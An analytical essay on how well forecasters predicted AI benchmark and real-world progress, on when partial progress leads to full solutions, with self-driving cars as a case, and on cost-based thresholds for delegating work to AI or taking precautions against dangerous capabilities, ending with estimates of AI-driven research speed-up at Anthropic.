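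FrontierMath had more errors than forecasters thought. The reasons listed with the Metaculus question included an error rate of about 10%, but Epoch AI's corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had made its problem impossible to pass, the best model at the end of 2025, which solved 40.7% of all the problems, would have solved 70% of the sound ones. An error doesn't always do that, so the model's real success rate on sound problems was probably between 41% and 70%. Part of the later rise to 94% may come from the corrections.

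### How did forecasters do on benchmarks?

Several groups have checked the forecasts they made from partial results like these. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated progress on three language-model benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on other questions, were furthest off.

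A later group of forecasters did better. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict results for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. The first five rows of the next table show the median forecasts, and the last two show forecasts for 2026 from the Institute's expert panel.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
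|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | too slow |
| Cybench (security exercises) | 62% | 82% | too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | too fast |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% | at least 33% | too slow |
| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | almost certainly too slow |

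The AI Digest's forecasters were unusual in that half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines later did about as well on the five benchmarks, so the results don't simply show that the boldest forecasters were right. Only the forecast for SWE-bench Verified overestimated progress, and that benchmark's faulty tests may explain much of the error.

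The coding forecast failed almost at once. The panel's experts made the forecast between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and also expected the best score to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test was small, though. A reader commenting on the Institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate between about 12% and 62%.

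The panel's horizon forecast shows more clearly where the experts went wrong. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is a doubling every seven months, the trend METR had measured for 2019 to 2025. With a doubling every four months, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours.

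The same experts predicted that models would first reach an eight-hour horizon, measured at 80% success, in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2028. Mythos Preview's horizon is 3.1 hours, which is 1.4 doublings short of eight. Even at the old rate, models would get there in early 2027, so the experts' date will be right only if progress slows sharply.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, had a similar problem with her own prediction. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, she predicted a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra raised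 her guess to more than 100 hours.

By November, press reports of METR's newest results suggested that models could finish tasks that take people about a working week. If those reports are right, Cotra's first median was too low, but her revision may have been too high. The January range would have just covered the result. Her median had more than quadrupled because of a single model whose horizon was very uncertain.

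Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published forecast revisions in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because 2025 hadn't brought unusually fast progress. A few months later, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that several new models in a row had done better than expected.

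The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Full validation could take years, but Todd says that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had himself put the chance of AI solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

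### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described fast progress towards AI that could automate its own research. It made many dated predictions, so the project could compare the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. If a milestone predicted to take 12 months took 16, progress was moving at 75% of the predicted pace.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that, as of February 2026, overall progress was at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. The 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace in their model, but at 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The mean pace across predictions was 75% when they gave equal weight to each prediction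 instead of each category.

In July they added a note that the pace looked more like 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Part of this change may come from the grading, because the August version left out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one, which had forecast much faster progress than occurred.

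By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought they had forecast progress that was too slow in one important respect. METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. AI alone would therefore account for a speed of about 1.7 times the old rate (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given it a chance of less than 4%.

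That conclusion depends on METR's estimate, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI's own contribution is smaller, and *AI 2027* may not have been too slow.

### Did forecasts of real-world effects do any better?

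They erred in both directions, and by larger amounts. The AI Digest's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But many assumed revenue would at most triple, which would have taken even the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion to only $19.2 billion.

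Revenue forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of the year, and according to Todd the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be at $38 billion in September, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. But Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

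Forecasters expected public concern about AI to grow faster than it did. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The AI Futures Project also overestimated public concern and called this its biggest predictive error, though it suspects that the survey question was a poor measure of how much people talk about AI. Todd says most forecasters expected little visible effect on employment and economic growth by now, and they were right.

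Forecasts of agents' progress on real research tasks also look too fast. By Naam's calculation, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of the tasks agents could handle by a factor of more than 100. Part of that gap may come from the error in the scenario's graph and from METR's practice of timing newcomers instead of insiders. If together these explained a factor of ten, the forecast would still be ten times too high, which is about 13 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

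A forecaster who learned only from the missed benchmark forecasts would predict faster change everywhere, and would then have done worse on public concern and on research tasks. The benchmark misses also aren't independent, because most come from the same two years, when progress sped up on work a program can check, as Epoch AI found for programming and mathematics. If that progress slowed, the same forecasters could overestimate progress on all of those benchmarks at once.

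## When does progress on part of a problem not lead to the whole?

Many of the forecasts in the previous section extrapolate from past results. An old objection in AI is that early successes may not lead towards the goal at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the contrary assumption the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's description of the belief that "we have been inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". Dreyfus also repeated a comparison by his brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

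A monkey climbing a tree does get closer to the moon. If it climbs ten metres this year and twenty next year, a chart of its height shows a doubling. But the tallest trees are a little over 100 metres high, and the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. Getting there takes a rocket, and practice at climbing trees won't help the monkey build one.

The reasoning that Dreyfus attacked has two premises and a conclusion:

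1. A method has solved an early or easy part of a problem.
2. The rest of the problem differs from that part only in degree, so more work of the same kind will solve it.
3. Therefore the method will eventually solve the whole problem.

The first premise is usually easy to check. People often leave the second unstated, and Dreyfus denied that it held for AI. He thought the obstacle was common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

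His argument doesn't show that the goal is out of reach. Someone who walks from Paris to Rome also starts with a first step, and gets there. To show that a method will fail, a critic has to name an obstacle and explain why the method can't get past it.

Mitchell applies the argument to more recent systems. People described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence, but she objects that success in a narrow area need not lie on a continuum with general ability. She also explains that a high score can mislead because of shortcut learning, in which a system picks up patterns in its training data that give the right answer for the wrong reason. An expense agent might learn that the largest attachment is always the hotel bill, and then fail when a claim includes a larger conference brochure. In 2021 Mitchell left open whether larger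 networks and more data would be enough for real understanding, or whether something more fundamental was missing.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that training language models, or training on text alone, will never produce human-level intelligence (Kahn 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He says that to plan, a system has to predict the consequences of its actions, which requires a model of the world. He thinks language models do well because language is easy compared with the physical world. As evidence, he pointed to the lack of household robots and of level-five self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person can.

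This argument is better than the monkey comparison because it identifies the obstacle. Its weak point is the premise that language models can't learn to predict what their actions will do. LeCun said in April that almost no current agents could, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Those games are far simpler than a kitchen, but the score is still hard to reconcile with a general inability to predict consequences.

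It is also unclear how strong LeCun's claim is. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him at a conference in June 2026 as saying there is "simply not a path" to human-level intelligence through language models. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), covering the same appearance, reports him saying that better language models could be one path, though a slow one. These are different forecasts, because a slow path would still lead to human-level intelligence.

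LeCun has a financial interest in the answer, since his company raised $1.03 billion to develop an alternative. The developers he criticises also have a financial interest. But Kahn reports that even Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and oversees its Gemini models, thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary.

The term "language model" also doesn't describe a fixed method. Developers now train these models on images as well as text, and reward them for completing tasks on a computer. If a system developed from today's models learns to do housework, LeCun could credit the additions while his opponents credit the language model. To avoid that dispute, they would have to agree now on what counts as the same method.

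### Limits that AI later passed

The usual reply to such critics is that AI has passed many of the limits they named. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm won 13 of 29 matches against people, though it lost to all the advanced players.

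The same thing happened with Bar-Hillel's best-known example. In 1960 he argued that no translation program could handle "The box was in the pen", because a reader has to know how big boxes and pens are to see that this pen is an enclosure. Language models eventually mastered the Winograd schemas, which are pronoun puzzles that require the same kind of knowledge. In one that Karnofsky quotes, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the system has to say which object "it" means.

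Karnofsky argues more broadly from his examples that until about ten years ago, anyone could name simple mental tasks that people did easily and AI did badly. He says it is now hard to name one that will stay out of AI's reach, or to design a test that will stay difficult for it. He doubts that bad tests alone explain this change, because practical uses of AI grew quickly over the same period.

The failure of earlier predictions is a good reason to distrust the next confident list of things AI will never do. But an obstacle may remain even if critics have misidentified it. A system can also pass a test without overcoming the limit the test was meant to detect. The Winograd schemas were supposed to defeat clever tricks, yet the first high scores on them were still suspect. Karnofsky himself allows that some human-level scores may come from heavy specialisation or from flaws in the tests.

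The method also often changed between the first success and the last, which the reply tends to leave out. In image recognition, errors fell sharply after 2012, when a deep neural network called AlexNet outperformed earlier approaches. Researchers have largely moved away from the rule-based AI that Dreyfus criticised in the 1960s. He was mostly right about that method, even though machines now do many of the things he thought it would never achieve.

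The history is stronger evidence that some AI system will solve a task than that today's method will. An employer who wants to know whether software will be filing her expense claims in five years doesn't need to know which method it will use, but an investor with all his money in one method needs to know whether that method will succeed.

### Signs of a ceiling

Suppose two developers use different methods to build an expense agent and keep adding computing power. Method A halves its error rate with each tenfold increase. Method B does the same for most of its errors, but it still gets at least 8% of claims wrong no matter how much computing power it has.

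| Computing power | A: claims correct | B: claims correct | Share of A's remaining errors removed | Share of B's remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 60% | 60% | | |
| 10× | 80% | 76% | 50% | 40% |
| 100× | 90% | 84% | 50% | 33% |
| 1,000× | 95% | 88% | 50% | 25% |
| 10,000× | 97.5% | 90% | 50% | 17% |

Method A gains 20 points, then 10, 5 and 2.5, while Method B gains 16, then 8, 4 and 2. For both methods, each gain is half the previous one, so shrinking gains don't show that a method is near its ceiling. The last two columns show how the methods differ. A removes half of its remaining errors each time, while B removes a shrinking share and can never get above 92%. After the first increase, though, the methods are only four points apart, a difference that a small test might not detect.

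A developer can often see the difference sooner by sorting the errors by type. Perhaps B's remaining 8% are all claims for which someone has to phone the hotel. Misread amounts become rare as computing power increases, but these claims fail as often as before. If more data and more attempts don't help either, the agent probably lacks something that none of these increases will provide. It could simply lack a telephone connection, in which case the limit comes from the harness rather than the method. Graders that reject correct work would produce the same pattern.

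The developer should also check whether gains carry over to tasks the agent hasn't seen. If its score rises from 60% to 90% on the forms it trained on, but only from 50% to 53% on another company's, it has mostly learned the first company's forms, perhaps through shortcuts of the kind Mitchell describes. A rise from 50% to 80% on the unfamiliar forms would suggest that it had learned something about expense claims in general. The safest test uses tasks written after the agent's training ended.

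### Self-driving cars, 1995–2026

Self-driving cars have a long enough history to try these ideas on.

| Date | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A Carnegie Mellon University car steered itself for about 98% of a 2,850-mile trip across the United States | A person worked the accelerator and brakes |
| 2004 | The best vehicle in a US military competition covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course | No vehicle finished |
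| 2005 | Five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course | No ordinary traffic |
| 2020 | Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public | Part of the Phoenix area only |
| May 2024 | Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week | A few markets |
| 2026 | Waymo provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week | 15 metropolitan areas, with no freeway rides since November |

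The ride figures come from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which also lists Tesla, Zoox and Motional as expanding competitors.

Measured by miles, the 1995 car already did more than 98% of the steering. Yet it took another 25 years for a company to offer the public driverless rides, and then only in one area. Forecasts made along the way were far too optimistic. Mitchell quotes a prediction in a 2015 *Guardian* headline that readers would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020, and a *Business Insider* forecast of 10 million self-driving cars by the same year. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Teslas with full self-driving within a year.

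Andrej Karpathy, who led the team behind Tesla's self-driving software, offered an explanation for such delays in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that each added "nine" of reliability takes about the same amount of work. Going from 90% to 99% adds one nine, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%, because each step removes nine tenths of the remaining failures. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there.

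El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports Waymo's figure of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in the areas it serves. Those drivers therefore complete 99.9996% of miles without one, or about 5.4 nines. An early car that completes 90% of miles without a serious mistake has one nine and needs another 4.4 to match them. At two years per nine, roughly Tesla's pace in Karpathy's account, that would take almost nine years. Less than a fifth of the work would be finished, though a passenger in the early car might think it was 90% done.

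Karpathy's claim is a rule of thumb based on his own experience, not a measured law. More money or a better method could make later nines of reliability come faster, while an obstacle of the kind Dreyfus described could prevent them altogether.

The number of nines also depends on what counts as a failure. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That rate amounts to 6.2 nines and, by the company's own figures, is 82% lower than the rate for human drivers. But *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that the cars stopped for help from remote staff 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. If we count those stops as failures, the cars have only 2.3 nines. Stopping to ask may help keep the cars safe, so it would be unfair to treat a stop like a crash,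 but the stops do show that the cars still can't handle every situation alone.

From the second to the third quarter of 2026, collisions of any severity in California fell from about 10.3 to 6.0 per million miles, while the rate of remote help didn't change. Two quarters are too few to establish a ceiling on progress, but a developer looking for one should start with the situations that make the cars stop.

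Some rare situations have caused trouble for driverless cars more than once. Waymo halted freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, and resumed them at the end of July after working on the problem. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone in California (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

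Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes two recalls, one over closed lanes and the other over intersections where a person directs traffic. An earlier recall came after a car drove onto a flooded road. Most human drivers can cope with a row of cones or a police officer's raised hand, but such situations are rare and vary a lot, so the cars get little practice with each version. Construction zones caused trouble again after a first repair, which is some evidence of a deeper problem. But one failed repair is also common in projects that later succeed, so the rate of these incidents after the next repair will be more informative.

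Whether self-driving cars have "arrived" depends on how we define the whole problem. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers around a city, so anyone who took the failed forecasts of 2020 as proof that this would never happen was wrong. But engineers haven't yet built a car that can replace a human driver anywhere, and if that was the goal, the optimists of 2015 were wrong by at least six years. Waymo's cars also rely on deep learning and laser sensors, which the car of 1995 didn't have, so their success doesn't show that the 1995 method would have succeeded.

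### "Almost right"

With a history like this, both sides can claim to have been right all along. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied such claims. He collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades and checked them against events. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that experts whose forecasts had failed often said they had been almost right. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power argued that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Some who had expected Quebec to leave Canada pointed to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. Others said they had only got the timing wrong.

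The defence that a forecast was almost right can be correct. The narrow referendum defeat was better evidence for the Quebec forecast than a heavy defeat would have been. Tetlock was suspicious because experts whose forecasts had come true seldom said they had been almost wrong. If a narrow loss counts in a theory's favour, a narrow win must support it less than an easy win would. There is the same reason to be suspicious of someone who calls an AI system's near miss a sign of coming success but never asks how close its successes came to failing.

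Critics of AI can also protect their views by raising the standard once a system has met it. Someone who said in 2015 that a driverless taxi would never cope with city traffic might now say the real test is freeways, and later that it is snow. Each demand may be reasonable, but if a new one follows every success, no result could change the critic's mind. Companies are tempted to lower the standard until they meet it. Mitchell mentions attempts to redefine "full self-driving" so that existing cars would qualify.

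People who ask for a stricter test aren't always changing the standard. The researchers who replaced the Winograd schemas did so to fix a specific flaw. When LeCun asked for level-five cars in 2026, he was using a definition that the engineering society SAE International had published in 2014.

Fixing the criteria in advance guards against both habits. A usable forecast might say that by the end of 2028, some company will have carried paying passengers on freeways in ten American metropolitan areas, with nobody at the wheel, for six months without a regulator suspending the service. The forecaster gives this a probability, say 60%, and names who will judge it. If the service reaches only nine areas, the forecast has failed, and she can't call it almost right. Nor can a critic who accepted the terms wait until the service meets them and then require that the cars also drive in snow.

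A bet forces both sides to accept the terms before either knows the result. In 2010, for example, Lee bet a friend about the future of autonomous vehicles, and won when the bet came due in March 2026.

The forecaster can still treat the nine areas as evidence if she writes down beforehand that she will also track the number of areas, and that fewer than five would make her think the remaining obstacles are deeper than she had believed. That way, she chooses how to interpret a near miss before she knows whom the rule will favour. If a criterion later proves faulty, as the questions in FrontierMath did, she can correct it openly and publish the result under both versions.

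## When should a threshold decide, and when a trend?

Even when both sides accept a criterion in advance, the right level for it depends on the decision. An employer who wants to hand work over to AI today needs a success rate high enough to save money. A company whose next model might help criminals break into computer networks has to decide what to do before anyone can be sure whether it would.

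### When is it worth letting the AI try first?

Suppose a person charges $400 for a job. An AI attempt costs $10, checking the result costs $100, and if the attempt fails, the person does the job after all. If *H* is the person's price, *c* the cost of the attempt, *v* the cost of checking and *p* the agent's success rate, trying the AI first costs on average

*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*) × *H*.

This is less than *H* when

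*p* > (*c* + *v*) ÷ *H*.

Here the threshold is 110 ÷ 400, or 27.5%. An agent that succeeds half the time lowers the average cost to $310 and saves $90 a job, although its success rate is far below the 99% that unattended work may require.

Most of the bar comes from the cost of checking the work. Redwood Research estimates that models cost roughly 3% as much as people on tasks at the models' 50% time horizon, which is close to the $10 model cost in this example. If a program could check the work for $5, the bar would fall below 4%. If the checker had to redo most of the job for $300, it would rise to 77.5%.

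The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure and that failed work is worthless. If either assumption is wrong, a failure costs more or less than $400. Writing *L* for the average cost of a failure, trying the AI first pays when

*p* > 1 − (*H* − *c* − *v*) ÷ *L*.

| What happens when the agent fails | Average cost of a failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| The checker always notices, and the person starts again | $400 | 27.5% |
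| The checker misses one failure in ten, at $2,000 each | $560 | 48% |
| The checker misses one failure in ten, at $10,000 each | $1,360 | 79% |
| The checker always notices, and the failed work saves the person a fifth of the job | $320 | 9% |
| The checker always notices, but untangling the failed work adds a fifth to the job | $480 | 40% |

If failed work saves the person 27.5% of the job, the required success rate drops to zero, and the AI is worth trying even if it never finishes. Partial credit is relevant to this decision only if it measures work that somebody can reuse. A claim form with every receipt attached and two wrong amounts probably saves time, but a spreadsheet with a mistake hidden in its formulas may take longer to repair than to replace.

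The agent's past scores don't appear in the formula, so a trend is no reason to delegate today. A trend does matter for spending that pays off later. Suppose the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, and the employer could buy a $10,000 tool that lasts two years and cuts the cost of checking from $100 to $20 a job. If the success rate stays at 10%, trying the AI first with the tool saves $10 a job, or $4,000 over two years at 200 jobs a year, so the tool isn't worth buying. But if the success rate reaches 50% in the second year, the tool saves $2,000 in the first year and $16,000 in the second, which is more than its price.

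### Why can a whole job wait on its weakest task?

A job usually consists of several tasks with different thresholds. Suppose a clerk files claims, answers questions, updates records and settles disputes with suppliers by phone. If agents reach the threshold for the first three tasks in 2027 and for the disputes in 2032, the employer can't automate the whole job until 2032. A forecast based on the average score across the four tasks would give a much earlier date.

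The savings before then depend on whether she can separate the tasks. If the disputes take up a tenth of the clerk's week and one person can handle them for ten offices, most of the savings come in 2027. If each office needs someone at the desk all day in case a supplier calls, each office has to keep paying a clerk.

A slow task also limits how much faster a whole project can go. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work 12 times as fast. If that were true of 55% of the company's research and the other 45% were unchanged, the whole would still take about half as long as before. The staff's answers are weak evidence, but even taken at face value they are compatible with METR's estimate that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

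### How much would people achieve for the same money?

Benchmark results often leave out the costs that a delegation decision depends on. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes them, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent improves something as much as people would for the same money. The agent is better value only at smaller budgets. The definition relies on agents running out of useful ideas sooner than people do.

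METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together improved training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1% improvement. METR's estimate of $2,500 per 1% assumes about 16 hours of work for each 1%.

Six models then started from the same record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which made no real gains, had horizons of zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, at $3,300, which means it achieved as much for that amount as people would, a gain of about 1.3%.

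An employer should normally switch to people before the horizon. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for its first $1,000 and only another 0.3% for the next $2,250. People would charge $2,500 for the first 1%, so stopping the agent at $1,000 saves $1,500. If the agent continues to $3,250, the employer saves nothing, because people would have delivered the same 1.3% improvement for the same money.

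The horizon is sensitive to the estimated human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. METR also counted changes that the contest's maintainer would reject. The maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain was fit to merge. People would charge about $2,250 for that 0.9% gain, so the horizon for usable work can't exceed that amount.

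These horizons are also small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the contest. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far done little to speed up progress on NanoGPT, though they may have helped people more. If agents stop falling behind at large budgets, they will no longer have an expenditure horizon on that problem. METR notes that if this happened across AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research, including those in several developers' safety policies.

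### Acting before anyone is sure

An employer who is slow to delegate work to a model loses some money, but a developer who waits for conclusive proof that a model is dangerous may not get it until the model is used in an attack.

Let *p* be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks on its own. The developer can take a precaution now or wait. If it acts and the model lacks the capability, the loss from the false alarm is *F*. If it waits and the model has the capability, the loss from the miss is *M*, the harm the precaution would have prevented minus the burden of taking it.

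Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and waiting has one of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm costs $10 million and a miss costs $190 million, the developer should take the precaution once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. Suppose that probability starts at 2%, and the model then nearly completes a simulated attack. If a dangerous model is three times as likely as a harmless one to get that close, the probability rises to 5.8%. The developer should now take the precaution, even though the model didn't complete the attack and probably isn't dangerous.

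A developer can choose among several precautions, and the probability needed to justify each one is different. So even though a miss could be extremely costly, a probability above zero does not necessarily justify stopping all work. The next table compares each response with doing nothing, using invented costs in millions of dollars.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above |
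|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict staff access to the model | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Delay the release by two months | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Cancel the model | 150 | 150 | 50% |

At a probability of 3%, the developer would restrict access but still release the model on time. Once it has restricted access, a delay prevents less additional harm, so the probability needed to justify a delay would be higher than the table shows.

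Nobody can calculate precisely how bad a catastrophe would be, but the rule uses only how many times worse a miss would be than a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss would be 100 times as bad should act at a probability of about 1%, and someone who thinks it would be ten times as bad should act at about 9%. Two people who disagree about a precaution can use the formula to find out whether they disagree about the model or about how bad the two errors would be.

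Some precautions also take time to prepare, and for these the trend matters as much as the current result. Suppose a developer needs eight months to secure a model against theft, and must finish by the time models can do 40-hour hacking tasks. If the length of the hacking tasks models can do doubles every four months, the work has to start when they can do ten-hour tasks. If it might double every three months, the work should start at about six-hour tasks. A developer that begins only when a model passes the 40-hour test will be eight months late.

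### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety policy. OpenAI gave no probability, and its statement would be true at 2% or at 60%. With the invented costs above, a 2% chance would justify restricting access, while a 60% chance might justify cancelling the model.

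A threshold's wording changes who has to prove what. When the evidence is unclear, a developer that acts only after confirming a capability will carry on, while one that acts whenever it can't rule the capability out will take precautions. The second approach suits precautions that are easy to take and reverse, because they need little evidence to justify them. It would be a poor basis for cancelling a product, since a cautious tester can rarely rule anything out completely.

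OpenAI chose one of the less disruptive precautions and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model, so by its own judgement the alarm was correct. The August decision would have been sensible whatever the later classification, if the probability that Astra was Critical was high enough at the time. OpenAI could make such statements more useful by publishing a probability range, such as 10–30%, and listing what it will do at each level.

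### A biology trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial reported in 2026 tested whether AI models from mid-2025 help novices with laboratory work in biology, which is relevant to whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Among the 153 participants, 5.2% of those with access to AI completed the whole procedure, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty interval included no effect.

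The full-completion result shows that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, because about 95% of the people who had AI still failed. It is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because only 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it succeeded. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from about a fifth of the completion rate without AI to nearly three times that rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%.

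The per-task estimate uses more of the data, since people who didn't finish still completed some tasks. If AI makes each task 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and a procedure requires three such tasks with independent outcomes, full completion would be about 2.7 times as likely. The trial's results are barely compatible with an effect that large, and are also compatible with no effect. Because the researchers chose the per-task analysis afterwards, the estimate is a good reason to run another trial but doesn't confirm an effect.

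Someone judging whether a novice with a mid-2025 model is likely to succeed should rely mainly on the completion rates. A developer deciding whether to restrict biological advice in a new model instead needs the probability that the model gives substantial help, and the trial leaves that probability well above zero. The trial's models are also more than a year older than the newest ones, so only repeating the trial with the same tasks could show a trend.

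### An estimate of 1.9 against a threshold of 2

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for the speed of AI progress. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company reaches it when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

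In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

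METR followed with an outside estimate on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table shows how much the answer depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range across analyses, and Infobae gives the earlier figure from the technical document for Haiku 5.5.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Range |
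|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 document | 1.7 | |
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 (95% interval) |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 | |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3–3 |

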